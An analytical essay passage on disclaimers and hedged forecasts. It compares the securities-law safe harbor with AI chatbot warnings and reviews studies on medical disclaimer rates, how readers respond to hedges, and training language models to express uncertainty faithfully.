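- The investors fail to prove that the speaker, or the executive who approved the forecast, actually knew it was false or misleading.

The protection applies only in private lawsuits, and it excludes forecasts made by mutual funds or in initial public offerings. Because meeting one condition is enough, most courts have concluded that adequate cautions protect a company even if its executives knew the forecast was false.

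Much therefore depends on the word "meaningful". Suppose a drug company forecasts that sales will grow by 10%. It could add that "actual results may differ", but this boilerplate fits every forecast and identifies no factor that could change the result. It could instead explain that the forecast assumes regulators will approve a new drug by June. An investor who doubts this can then expect lower sales. Courts ask for specific cautions because the law protects companies in return for this kind of information.

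Courts have disagreed about how much warning to require. In *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), a federal appeals court protected forecasts in press releases because sufficient warnings accompanied them, as FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements* explains. Another appeals court was more demanding in *Asher v. Baxter* (2004). According to a lawyer's article published by the law firm Paul Weiss, the decision allows investors to examine a company's internal documents before the court rules on the company's warnings, unless those warnings named the risk that materialized.

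A company can't know in advance which risk will materialize, so it has a reason to list every risk it can think of. Many annual reports also include a list of words, such as "expects" and "plans", that mark a sentence as forward-looking. The share that do so rose from 13% in 1996 to 91% in 2017. A sentence with "expects" gets the same label whether the company is nearly certain or merely hopeful.

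Even specific cautions usually leave out how likely the forecast is to fail. One drug company might be 90% sure of reaching its sales target and another only 55% sure, yet both could name the same dozen risks and receive the same protection. An investor reading the warnings couldn't tell which forecast was more likely to come true.

A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023) proposes paying more attention to reasons for doubting the speaker. It draws on the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision, under which an opinion can be misleading if the speaker hides that they investigated less, or ignored more contrary evidence, than a reasonable investor would expect. For example, a company might have to admit that it had not asked its main customers about next year's orders. Unlike a standard list of risks, such an admission would help investors tell careful forecasts from careless ones.

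### Before and after a loss

A hedge can inform readers so they make better decisions, or it can protect the speaker from blame and liability when a forecast fails. *Disclaiming the Future* (Asay and Hales, 2018) tested both effects on nonprofessional investors.

In Asay and Hales's first experiment, people who read a company's forecasts with a cautionary disclaimer understood that the forecasts might be unreliable. But there was little evidence that the disclaimer changed how much the forecasts influenced their valuations of the company.

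The second experiment tested how people judged a company after losing money on it. Those who had seen a disclaimer felt less wronged and less entitled to compensation. Afterward, they seemed to treat the disclaimer as a warning that should have protected them, although the first experiment suggests that it would barely have affected their choice. People still felt more wronged when the evidence suggested that managers had knowingly misled them, but CFO reports that the disclaimer softened their reaction even then.

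Investors could therefore be worse off with the disclaimer, since it does little to prevent a loss and makes them less inclined to seek compensation afterward. Asay and Hales conclude that their results support courts that have narrowed the safe harbor.

A rule requiring warnings can easily protect speakers without informing readers. A warning often protects the speaker just by being on the page, but it informs readers only if they notice it, understand it, learn something new from it and act differently as a result. A company chooses the wording, pays for the lawsuits and doesn't bear its readers' losses, so it has good reason to perfect the legal language and little reason to test it on readers. A developer that displays a standing warning under its chatbot's answers has the same incentives.

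### Protection as an incentive to forecast

Protecting speakers can still benefit readers if it leads to more forecasts. Ripken's *Predictions, Projections, and Precautions* explains that investors want companies' predictions, but companies hesitate to publish them because investors may sue when a prediction fails. Congress designed the safe harbor to overcome this reluctance. Wiggin and Dana's *Forward-Looking Statements Are Given Safe Harbor by Congress* also says that many companies had avoided forecasts for fear of being sued.

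If the incentive works, a warning is worth having even if everyone ignores it, because the public gets forecasts it would otherwise go without. The importer was far better off with forecasts and a fixed warning she ignored than with no forecasts. Similarly, an AI developer that would otherwise make its system refuse questions about elections or share prices might let it answer if a disclaimer limited the developer's liability.

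The companies' earlier reluctance is a reason to expect more forecasts under the safe harbor, but it doesn't show how many more they published. It is also unclear whether companies would stop forecasting if courts rejected weak cautions. After *Asher*, some commentators predicted that companies would forecast less, for fear of long and expensive disputes over internal documents. The lawyer writing for Paul Weiss later reported that fears of the safe harbor's demise had not come true. His view suggests that courts can require more specific cautions without destroying the protection, though a count of forecasts before and after the decision would be stronger evidence.

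Honest forecasters also have some protection without a warning, because investors must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. In the *Advanta* case of 1999, an appeals court rejected claims about a company's forecasts because the investors had not specifically alleged such knowledge. A warning helps an honest company mainly because it can end a lawsuit early, before the costly search through internal documents, but it may be a dishonest company's only defense. Because warnings protect both, they encourage some forecasts that readers would be better off without.

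Regulators can instead demand information that helps people judge a forecast. According to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a label with meaningful cautions used to be enough for the safe harbor, but since July 1, 2024 companies should also follow new SEC rules on how they present projections. Projecting sales without a measure of profit would generally count as misleading. SEC staff generally object when a company bases a projection on its past results without showing those results at least as prominently. Showing both lets investors compare a forecast of 10% growth with what the company has achieved before.

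## Standing warnings on AI chatbots

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, comes with a blanket hedge, a disclaimer that users should check important facts. But OpenAI's rules for the answers themselves call for hedges that vary from one answer to the next.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, gives them the rule of thumb to express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". This resembles the importer's action threshold of 20%. She would act the same way whether the chance of a strike was 85% or 95%, but a change from 15% to 25% would alter her decision. The model seldom has a user's threshold to work from, so OpenAI offers rougher guidance, which is to be more explicit about uncertainty when it is greater and when a wrong answer would do more harm. OpenAI lists predictions among the causes of uncertainty but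 doesn't require a hedge on every one.

OpenAI also ranks the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. How much hedging this ranking favors depends on the gaps between the results, which OpenAI doesn't specify. Suppose the results score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4 points. A model with a chance p of being right would average 6p − 4 points for a confident answer and 2p − 1 for a hedged one. It should then answer confidently when p is above 75%, hedge between 50% and 75%, and give no answer below 50%. If a confident wrong answer scored −2 instead of −4, hedging would never be the best choice.

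The ranking suits questions with a right answer better than forecasts. With these points, a model that put the chance of a strike at 10% would answer "no" without a hedge, because it would be right nine times in ten. Rounding like this cost the orchard grower more than a vague phrase did.

By default, OpenAI wants its models to express doubt in conversational language and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. Its suggested phrases include "I think", "I believe" and "It might be". Kent's colleagues used "we believe" as a blanket hedge, and "might" is as vague as "may". The rule is a guideline, the lowest of the document's five levels of authority, so the importer can get a number by asking for one, provided she knows it is available.

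OpenAI treats some hedges as mistakes. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, a model breaks OpenAI's rules if it answers only that the reason is hard to know and everything is speculation. It should describe the reported reasons and add that neither company has confirmed them. In another example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive it. OpenAI rejects the reply that she surely will and approves an honest reply that declines to forecast, in which the model explains that it can't predict her response.

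OpenAI's rule for legal, medical and financial advice comes closest to a compulsory hedge. The model should briefly say that it is not a professional, recommend seeing one, or do both. A disclaimer alone is not enough, so a model asked whether to buy a company's shares should also offer useful information, such as the arguments for and against.

These rules describe a goal. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the document a "north star" toward which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the rules called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

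### Legal duties

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) summarizes Article 50, the transparency rule in the European Union's AI Act, as requiring that users be informed and that AI-generated content be identifiable. From such a label, the importer learns that a machine wrote her forecast, but not how likely the forecast is to come true. A company could therefore comply with the rule and still present every prediction as a certainty.

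A disclaimer may protect a chatbot's owner less than the safe harbor protects a company that forecasts its own profits. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The dispute was not about a forecast, so the case does not settle how a tribunal would treat a forecast that came with a warning.

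In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began a campaign against allegedly deceptive claims that companies make about their AI products. Such claims can cancel the effect of a disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the company that posts the warning also markets the system, and that people told that a tool is reliable may see no need to check its answers.

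### Disclaimers in medical answers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) counted how often AI models add disclaimers without being asked. The researchers put 500 questions to 17 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The questions came from common online searches, with 100 in each of five categories. The researchers asked each question three times in early 2025, so the years in their results are the models' release years.

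An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if the model stated explicitly that it was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count. The average share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

The 2022 figure rests on a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and even that model did not hedge everything.

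| Type of question | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | All models, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 80.7% | 12.6% |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Test results | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Medication safety and interactions | 0.3% | 2.5% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to four in five answers about mental health and to almost none about drug interactions, where a wrong answer can also be dangerous. Among models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. Two of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never included one.

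Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through developer APIs, so they counted only disclaimers in the models' answers, not the standing warning that visitors see on ChatGPT's website. The disclaimers in the answers could nearly vanish while that warning stayed in place.

The researchers also showed models 1,500 medical images and reported that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model that added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers on chest X-rays and about 26% of those on mammograms and skin. A plain average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%, which is still a decline but a much smaller one.

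Other studies have found far higher rates. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of 250 answers to text questions, including all those from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The share dropped to 28% when the question included an image. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays. For mammograms, Sharma and colleagues had found them in 11.7% of answers from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and in none from the November version. The prompts differed, and each team chose what to count as a disclaimer, so the fall to under 1% applies to one set of questions and one strict definition.

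Disclaimers are more useful to patients when they appear on the answers that deserve doubt. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* checked this with ten fictional cases of urgent eye problems. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often the answers to a case included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. The disclaimers would therefore have given patients almost no help in deciding which answers to trust.

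Sharma and colleagues found that models that read images more accurately added fewer disclaimers to their answers about them, with a correlation of −0.64. They consider this a safety concern because even an accurate model is no substitute for a doctor. But readers would also want fewer disclaimers as answers improve, provided the correct answers are the ones that lose them. The correlation can't show whether that happened, because it compares whole models. It may also reflect age, if newer models were both more accurate and less likely to add disclaimers.

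Models also added disclaimers more often when an image suggested a serious condition. GPT-4 Turbo included one for 34% of all mammograms and for 52% of those in the category most suggestive of cancer. However, seriousness is different from uncertainty, since a scan can show an obvious tumor and a model can be unsure about a harmless rash.

The researchers propose that every medical answer include a disclaimer as a "non-optional safety feature", with its content adapted to the severity of the case, the potential for harm and the chance that the user will misunderstand. Because the content would vary with the stakes, a patient could learn from it that a mistake would be harmful, but not how likely a mistake is. If one model put the chance of a serious infection at 2% and another put it at 40%, both answers could carry the same warning. The study measured only what models write, so it provides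 no evidence that patients would act more wisely if the disclaimers returned.

### From doubting an answer to acting differently

A warning improves a decision only if the reader takes several steps. Blanchard and colleagues, who reviewed research on chatbots and similar AI advisers, separate skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). They also distinguish trying to check an answer from succeeding. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells the importer that the dockworkers' contract runs for another year, so a strike is unlikely. For the warning to help, she would have to doubt this, look for the contract, find the real expiry date and reroute her shipment. If half of the readers who reach each of the first three steps complete it, and everyone who finds the error acts on it, the warning changes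 one decision in eight.

Forecasts are harder to check than facts. The importer can look up when the contract expires, but not whether the dockworkers will strike. She can only examine the facts behind the forecast or compare it with other forecasts. A warning to check important information is therefore less useful for a prediction than for a historical date. Experiments with factual answers may overstate how useful the warning is for forecasts.

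Most researchers have measured only whether people rely on the AI's answers. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies, all of which examined reliance. Six also examined whether people verified the answers, and two examined skepticism. So when a warning fails, researchers usually can't tell whether people missed the warning, believed it but didn't check the answer, or checked and found no errors.

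General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods in the review. In a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Those who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes were just as likely to take its advice as those who saw no warning. Spearing and colleagues tried to discredit AI as a source before people read false statements it had produced. Participants became more skeptical of AI in general, but the false statements influenced them as much as before. In another experiment, a disclaimer reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally didn't help people rely on the right answers.

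Something similar happened with mutual fund advertisements, where people agreed with the warning and chased past returns anyway. A person can believe that chatbots make mistakes and still have no reason to think a particular answer is wrong.

More specific help seems to work better, although the evidence is thin. People became better at catching an AI system's errors in all three kinds of task tested when Cabrera and colleagues told them where it tended to fail. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier. Explanations without sources made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike.

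More doubt does not always help, because people can also fail to benefit from good advice. Bean and colleagues ran a study with 1,298 members of the public. AI models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual resources. The study didn't test warnings, but the gap seems to have come from how people and the models interacted, and a warning that only lowered trust in every answer would probably not have closed it.

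General awareness that chatbots make mistakes can achieve little, even among lawyers, who have strong professional reasons to check. Courts in several countries have penalized lawyers for filing documents with citations that AI had invented, and one public database listed 1,434 cases of such fabricated material by May 2026. The database omits lawyers who did check, perhaps because of a warning, so it can't show how often warnings fail.

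### Getting used to a warning

People respond less to a signal the more often they encounter it, which psychologists call habituation. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem this creates for designers of computer security warnings: a warning that interrupts people can be effective but gets in their way, while one that appears repeatedly or without a clear connection to the situation can lose their attention. The warning under a chatbot's answers appears every time and doesn't interrupt anybody, so people are especially likely to stop noticing it.

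Habituation is only one reason people ignore warnings. They may also notice a warning and correctly conclude that it tells them nothing new. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, for example, most people who saw the investment warning later recognized it, but it had no detectable effect on their preferences. A new color or a bolder typeface might counter habituation, but it wouldn't add any information.

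Elangovan and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with a browser extension in which a second AI model checks each chatbot answer for 14 kinds of trouble, including overconfidence and likely fabrication. If it finds one, a small label appears under the answer, which the user can click for an explanation. The tool usually highlights the relevant passage too. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all reported becoming more aware of possible harms, and one wrote that chatbots "may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought". This awareness did not necessarily change their behavior discernibly. If flags tied to particular passages don't reliably change what people do, a standing warning is unlikely to do better.

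In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) makes a stronger claim, that disclaimers can backfire because some people take them as a sign of honesty and trust the AI system more. Fifty-two people read short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each text and how much the disclaimer had influenced them, giving 378 sets of ratings.

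The design of Todkar's study can't support the claim that disclaimers raise trust. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 on average when there was no disclaimer, and at 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one, so the question doesn't measure influence well. The disclaimer's placement had no statistically significant effect. Todkar reports average trust for each subject but doesn't make the comparison the claim needs, between trust in texts with and without a disclaimer. Participants also didn't have to make any decisions that could turn out well or badly. The claim rests mainly on written comments, such as one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. That reaction is plausible, but the claim is still a hypothesis that deserves a proper experiment.

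### The case for keeping a fixed warning

A standing warning takes almost no effort to display, and because it sits outside the answer, readers who ignore it lose nothing. A warning inside every answer, however, lengthens the reply, and a model might write it in place of something more useful.

Standing warnings help new users most. Someone asking a chatbot about next year's mortgage rates for the first time may not know that it can invent figures, and a one-sentence warning can tell them. Researchers could easily miss this benefit. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 readers don't know that chatbots make mistakes, and the warning persuades half of them to check an answer. The share of all readers who check might then rise from 30% to 31%. An experiment would need more than 30,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If one in ten of the new checkers finds an error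 that would have cost 100, the warning saves 100 for every 1,000 readers. That makes the warning worthwhile, as long as it doesn't lead other readers to reject sound answers worth more than that.

The medical students in the trial probably already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, so a warning that failed with them could still help a person who has never used a chatbot.

This argument weakens as people gain experience with AI. According to *Large language models in nephrology*, some experts want every piece of AI advice for patients to carry a disclaimer and a prompt to double-check it, "at least in this early phase". More than a billion people now use AI, so a growing share of readers already know what the disclaimer tells them. A developer could show it prominently to new users and less often to regular users, which would also slow habituation.

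A warning's value also depends on what it tells people to do. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* cites a survey in which people without regular access to primary care were particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice. For them, "ask your doctor" may mean a long wait or a bill they can't afford, while patients who can easily reach a doctor can follow the same advice with little delay or expense.

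## Hedges that vary with the chatbot's confidence

A chatbot can express doubt about some answers and state others plainly, instead of showing the same warning under every answer. People could then use the hedges to decide which answers to check. The hedges help only if readers respond to them and they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how readers respond. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory, using any resources they liked. One group had no AI help. The other three saw lightly edited answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

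One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me that") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" | No AI answers |
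|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Answered correctly when the system was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Answered correctly when the system was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

The first-person hedge lowered agreement with the system and raised accuracy. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects in the same direction, and these could be due to chance. Both groups did better on the questions the system got wrong and no worse on those it got right. But people without AI answers did best. They reported using their own web searches for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw AI answers without hedges.

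Compared with unhedged answers in the same group, first-person hedges lowered people's accuracy by 3 or 4 percentage points when the system was right and raised it by 8 when it was wrong. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy by 12 points on right answers and raised it by 15 on wrong ones. The hedges helped on balance because half of the system's answers were wrong. If people reacted the same way to a better system, first-person hedges placed at random would do more harm than good once the system was right more than about 70% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 57%. With a system that was right nine times in ten, a random impersonal hedge would lower accuracy on the hedged answers by 9 points.

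The first-person hedge also seems to have made people warier of answers without a hedge. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, 44% of this group still got the question right, compared with 33% of people who never saw a hedge. The impersonal hedge did not have this side effect. People in that group agreed with 85% of unhedged answers and 71% of hedged ones. A chatbot whose hedges followed its confidence would need readers to treat hedged and unhedged answers differently, as this group did, so the impersonal wording may suit it better, even though it raised accuracy less here.

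People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again. Gaertig and Simmons similarly found that people rate advisers lower when they open with "I am not sure". Most participants thought the hedges meant that the system had trouble answering the question, but a few suspected that it was avoiding liability. Kim and colleagues advise regulators against blanket requirements on how AI systems express uncertainty, at least until there is more research.

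### Wording matched to the model's confidence

Readers cannot normally see how confident a model is. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, but the user sees only the chosen answer and its explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information people lose as a result. In an announcement by UC Irvine (2025), his university, Steyvers names two gaps between models and their readers:

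- The calibration gap is the extent to which readers' confidence in the answers is less well calibrated than the model's.
- The discrimination gap is the extent to which readers are worse than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% confident in half of its answers and 50% confident in the rest, so 70% of its answers are right. A reader who assumes every answer has a 90% chance of being right is overconfident by 20 points on average. Lowering that estimate to 70% would make the reader calibrated, but they still couldn't tell which answers to check.

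Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. If ties count as half, the model in the example scores about 0.74 and both readers score 0.5.

In the study, 301 participants each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. The questions were either multiple-choice questions from ten academic subjects or short trivia questions. In the first experiment, participants read the model's usual explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 for discrimination, a measure of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, while the participants' estimates scored only 0.59 or 0.60. Their estimates were also much less well calibrated than the models' confidence,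 and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly trusted the models too much.

In the second experiment, the explanations described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them identify the right answers. A long, carefully reasoned forecast could therefore seem more reliable than a short one with the same probability.

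Steyvers and colleagues gave each answer a level of hedging without regard to the model's confidence. To see what matched hedges would do, they kept only the judgments in which the hedging happened to match the confidence, such as a "not sure" explanation for a low-confidence answer. In this subset, both gaps narrowed for all three models. The result is a simulation, as no participant used a chatbot whose hedges consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the hedges more. According to Kim and colleagues, Radensky and colleagues came closer to testing this with a music recommendation system. Accurate signals of confidence raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance, though some people may still have relied on the system too little.

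Matching the wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. Participants judged each of the model's multiple-choice answers and then gave their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. With matched hedges, people were better at recognizing doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to replace them with better ones.

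### Hedges that failed to help

Other experiments are less encouraging. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three ways of preventing overreliance. Four hundred people answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

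One group of participants saw only the advice. A second group saw it with a fixed disclaimer that included a request to verify the information, and a third saw it with the model's less probable words highlighted in red or pink. A fourth group saw an argument for the answer that never stated the answer. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The last row is the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice, so a higher number means people relied on the model more selectively.

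| | Advice only | Fixed disclaimer | Highlighted words | Unstated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed good advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Rejected bad advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

The highlighting and the unstated answer made people reject more bad advice, but they seem to have made people reject more good advice too. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. On the jars, the highlighting made people less likely to adopt good advice in full (30%, compared with 47% for advice alone). None of the methods significantly improved people's final performance on either task.

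Surprisingly, a blanket hedge did better than highlighting that varied from word to word. One reason may be that the colors showed how likely the model was to write each word, which is a poor guide to whether a statement is true. If a model splits nearly all its probability between "large" and "big", either word can be marked as uncertain even though both express the same fact. The disclaimer's advantage may also be due to chance, because the result only just reached statistical significance and Bo and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. Even if the advantage is real, it may not last. Each participant saw just four pieces of advice, and the researchers acknowledge that a static disclaimer may lose its effect as people get used to it.

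Readers might do better if they could see which parts of the model's reasoning are uncertain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They had 192 people answer eight medical questions like those Kim and colleagues used, and half of the AI answers were again wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw either one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

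No display made people more accurate. The group without uncertainty information answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, and the other groups between 61.7% and 64.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Shaded words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram made people check less, and some seem to have treated it as a substitute for checking. People who saw it clicked on links for 32% of the answers, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and they searched the web less often.

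Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores failed to help partly because models are often overconfident, even when wrong. If so, hedges that vary with a model's stated confidence can still mislead readers, because that confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right.

### Trust before and after the answer comes out

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways they checked its answers.

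The same researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about houseplant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong. Depending on the group, the answer came with a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), links to sources, sources with hedged or confident wording, or nothing extra.

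The signals of confidence barely changed how accurate people thought the answers were. On a five-point scale, answers marked as confident averaged 3.77 and those marked as doubtful 3.62. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer significantly affected their trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The experiment measured opinions and involved no decisions. Each participant also saw only one answer, so they could not learn whether the signals were reliable.

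People may have responded weakly because they disagreed about what the numbers meant. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer. Someone who believes this may check confident answers less than someone who takes "85%" to mean a 15% chance of error.

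Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should lean toward stating too little confidence, because users lose more trust over a confident mistake than over a doubtful answer that turns out right. But protecting the chatbot's reputation this way may not help its users. If a chatbot labels a sound answer as doubtful, a user may reject the answer or waste time checking it.

Xu, Song and Lee's findings could also support a uniform level of caution. In their experiment, 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with suggestions from a simulated AI assistant that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the best performance, trust and satisfaction, regardless of the assistant's accuracy. A moderate hedge may encourage players to think for themselves without making them ignore the suggestion. But the study did not compare these levels with hedges that varied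 with the assistant's confidence, and a wrong guess in a game has minor consequences.

### Measuring whether hedges are faithful

A chatbot's hedges are faithful if they match its own confidence. In 2024, Yona and colleagues proposed a way to measure this that doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, describe and use the method, which compares two numbers between 0 and 1:

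- Confidence is the share of the model's repeated answers to the same question that do not contradict the answer under test.
- Decisiveness is how certain the answer sounds. A second language model judges this from the wording, so a plain statement scores 1 and "possible" scores about 0.5.

The score for a single claim is then

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a film ten times and names the same director in six of the answers. Its confidence in that name is 0.6. If it states the name as a fact, its decisiveness is 1, which exceeds its confidence by 0.4, so the score is 0.6. If it says the director is "likely" to be that person, and the judge rates the decisiveness of that wording at 0.6, the score is 1.

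To score a model, the researchers sort its answers into ten bands by confidence, average the scores within each band, and average the ten results. This gives low-confidence answers as much weight as high-confidence ones. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 while the confidence in the ten bands averages 0.5.

Yona and colleagues found that models often sounded sure of answers that they contradicted when asked again. Telling the models to hedge when they were uncertain helped only a little.

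A year later, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, were more hopeful about such instructions. They asked people to rate how confident thousands of hedged answers sounded, and trained a small program to predict those ratings. They used it to compare models' hedges with whether the answers were correct. Most of the models they tested, including GPT-5, did poorly by default. The table shows the results for the smaller GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions. Discrimination means the same as in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, and calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers.

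| Question set | Measure | Default wording | Told to hedge when unsure | Confidence as a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Discrimination | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| SimpleQA | Calibration error | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| NQ-Open | Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| NQ-Open | Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| PopQA | Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| PopQA | Calibration error | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

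The instruction improved every figure, but on two of the three sets the hedges still distinguished right answers from wrong ones only modestly better than chance. Tao and colleagues also disagree with Yona and colleagues less than it seems, because Yona and colleagues compared hedges with how consistent a model's answers were, while Tao and colleagues compared them with whether the answers were correct.

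On NQ-Open and PopQA, confidence stated in numbers was worse calibrated than confidence stated in words, but much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The numbers would therefore be more useful to anyone who could correct them using a record of past answers.

### Training a model to hedge

Developers can train a model to match its hedges more closely to its confidence. Eikema and colleagues did this with a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. For each of 5,654 trivia questions, they collected ten answers from a model and scored its confidence in each one by how well it agreed with the rest. They then added a matching hedge from a fixed list, such as "possible" for a confidence of 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 and "certain" above 0.90, and trained the model on its own hedged answers. The trained model adds a hedge without first generating ten answers to compare.

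They tried the method on three small open models. In one version, another model worked the hedge into the sentence ("It is very likely that..."). In the other, a short phrase followed the answer ("It is very likely."). The table gives the faithfulness scores.

| Model | Usual instructions | Asked to express uncertainty | Trained, hedge within the sentence | Trained, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
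| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The largest model's accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the set, on two sets of questions that were not in its training. The method takes little computing time. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training each model took about two and a half hours on one processor.

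These scores alone do not prove that the hedges vary with confidence. Eikema and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence, but a model that hedged every answer identically could score much higher. If it called every answer "possible", its decisiveness would be constant at about 0.5. If its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between decisiveness and confidence would be 0.25 and the score would be 0.75, about as high as those of the trained models. A better test would also measure how strongly decisiveness correlates with confidence.

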